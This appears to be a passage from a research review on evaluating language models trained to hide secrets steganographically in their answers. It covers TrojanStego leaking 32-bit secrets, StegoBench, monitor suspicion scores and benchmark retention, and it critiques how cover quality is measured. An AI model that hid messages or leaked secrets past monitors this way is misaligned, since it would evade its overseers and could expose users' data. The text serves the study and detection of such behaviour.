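Once a suspicion score reaches the end of its scale, it can't register further change. The score also came from the kind of monitor that the encoder was trained to satisfy, so a new monitor might rate the encoder's output as more suspicious. The speed of learning is a reason to design the reward carefully from the start, since a hundred steps would be enough for an encoder to learn unwanted behavior.

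### Two figures from 2025 and a benchmark from 2026

Karpov, Adeleke and colleagues (2025) studied both prompted and trained encoders in *The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models*, an earlier study that shares an author with NEST. The best result was 65% accuracy at 24 bits for prompted encoders and 60% at 4 bits for trained ones. These results alone don't show that training made the encoders worse, even though $0.65 \times 24$ is 15.6 bits per text and $0.60 \times 4$ is only 2.4.

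The prompted and trained figures were measured under conditions too different for a direct comparison. The prompted figure comes from commercial models and measures undetected accuracy, so a message had to get past a monitor as well as be decoded correctly. The trained figure comes from open models, and in the colour experiment that illustrates the training, the encoder and decoder were rewarded for accurate decoding. Avoiding detection depends on how the text looks, and accurate decoding depends on recovering the payload, so neither measures how good the text is as an answer. Both figures are also the best of several results, so they show what is possible more than what is typical.

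*StegoBench* (2026) covers many more encoding rules. It fine-tunes models on 18 of them, ranging from word substitution to control over the structure of the text or the distribution of words. Fine-tuning worked for rules that required only local word choices. It was far less reliable for rules that required control over structure or distribution, and several of these collapsed during training. Larger models often did no better than small and mid-sized ones on the learnable rules.

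The main score is the hidden bit error rate, the share of payload bits recovered incorrectly. It ranged from 0.007 to 0.032 for one word-based rule and from 0.002 to 0.017 for another. If errors are independent, a 32-bit payload arrives intact 80% of the time at a rate of 0.007 and 35% of the time at 0.032.

According to the study's abstract, the benchmark compares trainability, detectability and failure modes. The abstract mentions no score for whether the visible text fulfils the cover task. Judging by the abstract, the low error rates show that models can learn to carry out certain encoding rules, but not whether a reader would want the resulting text.

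### New secrets on familiar prompts

A trained encoder may have practised on the prompts used in the test, a problem that hardly arises with prompting. In *TrojanStego*, Meier, Wahle and colleagues (2025) trained two small open models to leak 32-bit secrets through their answers. They report results separately for prompts used in training and for new ones. Each cell shows how often the whole secret could be read, using secrets that were not in the training data. Full training adjusts all of a model's weights, and light training adds a small set of new ones.

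| Model | Training | Prompts used in training | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | full | 87.4% | 56.1% |
| Llama 8B | light | 89.9% | 26.7% |
| Ministral 8B | full | 78.0% | 59.7% |
| Ministral 8B | light | 65.9% | 15.2% |

The models' learning was tied closely to the cover prompts used in training. The lightly trained Llama model looks like the best encoder on familiar prompts, but it loses more than two thirds of its score on new ones. New secrets made little difference. With full training and familiar prompts, Llama's rate was 86.5% for secrets used in training and 87.4% for new ones.

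The abstract describes the 87% as accuracy on "held-out prompts", but the results table lists it for prompts used in training, with new secrets. The relevant figure for how the encoder would do on the next user's question is 56%.

Cover quality could suffer from the same problem. An encoder trained ten thousand times on one restaurant prompt may have learned a handful of good reviews that suit most payloads, and a judge would rate them highly. *Scales of AI Covert Communication* drew its strategies from repeated attempts at one summary of one famous novel, and it doesn't show how well they would work on a document the encoder hadn't seen. The experimenter should split the cover prompts before training and keep one part for the final test.

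### Benchmark scores as a stand-in for cover quality

Researchers who train an encoder often want to show that the training did no harm. They usually compare the model's scores on standard benchmarks before and after training, and if the scores have not dropped, they report that the model has kept its capabilities. Readers may take this to mean that the model's answers are still good when they carry a payload.

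*Now You (Still) See Me* (Westphal, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) provides a good test case. The researchers trained five open models to hide 32-bit secrets, then studied how to detect such models from their internal states. They also ran six benchmarks on each model before and after training. The table shows the changes, in percentage points, for the first stage of training.

| Model | Secrets read exactly | Average benchmark change | Largest fall on one benchmark |
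|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-14B | 37.5% | −0.8 | −3.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.0% | −1.5 | −3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.5% | −1.3 | −3.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.5% | −3.7 | −7.4 |
| Ministral-8B | 61.5% | −6.4 | −11.8 |

The paper describes most of the individual changes as within two points of zero, but only 14 of the 30 in its table are. The average changes are still small for three of the five models, and one might conclude that hiding a secret lowers Phi-4-14B's score by less than a point.

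The trained models were almost certainly not sending secrets during the benchmarks, though. The paper doesn't say this outright, but the set-up implies it. Westphal and colleagues measured recovery separately, on held-out prompts that came with secrets. They mention no secrets in the benchmark questions, and they describe the trained models as behaving normally on queries that don't call for hiding.

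The format of the tests supports the same conclusion. Five of the six (MMLU, ARC-C, HellaSwag, TruthfulQA and WinoGrande) are usually run as multiple-choice tests, often by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to the listed options, so the model may not write anything. Even when it does, a single letter has far too few acceptable versions to carry 32 bits. Only GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, normally requires a worked solution, which has some room for a hidden message. But GSM8K was also one of the sources of the training data, so it is a poor test of whether training left the model's abilities intact.

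The benchmark columns therefore compare the original model with the trained model when neither is hiding a message. Cover quality is the quality of the text the trained model writes while hiding one, and the study reports no score for it. Training can produce a model that answers normally until a secret appears in the prompt and writes badly from then on, and the benchmark scores would not reveal this.

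Results from Meier and colleagues suggest that this is a practical worry. Their fully trained Llama model kept its scores on two reasoning benchmarks, GPQA and MuSR, and even gained slightly. But when three annotators saw 100 pairs of answers, one from a tampered model and one from a clean one, their majority vote picked out the tampered Llama model 91% of the time and the tampered Ministral model 86% of the time. On single answers they were right about 80% of the time. They mentioned odd spellings and capital letters as clues. (The abstract says that the models can evade human detection, which is hard to square with these figures.)

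The annotators were looking for tampering and did not grade the answers, so this is evidence about how suspicious the answers looked, not how good they were. The answers were also much shorter than usual, averaging 147 tokens instead of 235 for the fully trained Llama model, and their length may have made some of them easier to spot. Still, people could see something in the text that did not show up at all on two benchmarks.

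Scores did fall on IFEval, the benchmark closest to a cover task, which asks the model to write text that follows precise instructions. They dropped by 19.4% for the fully trained Llama model and 55.3% for the fully trained Ministral model. Meier and colleagues suspect that hiding a message limits the model's wording in ways that conflict with the exact wording the test requires. If so, the habit of encoding was still active during the benchmark, and a before-and-after comparison separates hiding from not hiding less cleanly than it appears to.

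A trained encoder therefore needs more than one baseline. Suppose the original model's reviews average 8.2 and there are two trained encoders.

| | Original model, nothing to hide | Trained model, nothing to hide | Trained model, with a payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder A | 8.2 | 8.1 | 6.4 |
| Encoder B | 8.2 | 6.6 | 6.5 |

A easily passes the benchmark retention test, which compares the first two columns, and B easily passes the usual payload-free baseline test, which compares the last two. But the person who asked for a review loses 1.8 points with A and 1.7 with B, and only a comparison of the first column with the last shows both losses. The quality margin should apply to that comparison. The middle column is still useful because it shows whether the harm comes from the payload or from the training.

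A further control can show whether hiding messages contributes to the harm. Meier and colleagues attribute the shorter answers to their training examples, which they had limited in length to save computing time. A model trained on equally short examples without secrets would probably write short answers too. If judges mark it down as much as the encoder, the encoder's low marks reflect how it was trained and are little evidence of how much carrying a payload harms the answers.

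Benchmark retention is a good test of whether a tampered model would pass the checks a company normally runs before adopting it. To measure cover quality, the model must also hide a payload while it takes the benchmark. This would be fairly simple with GSM8K. The trained model would solve the same problems with and without a secret to hide, and the experimenter would score the answers and the recovery of the secret on the same solutions.
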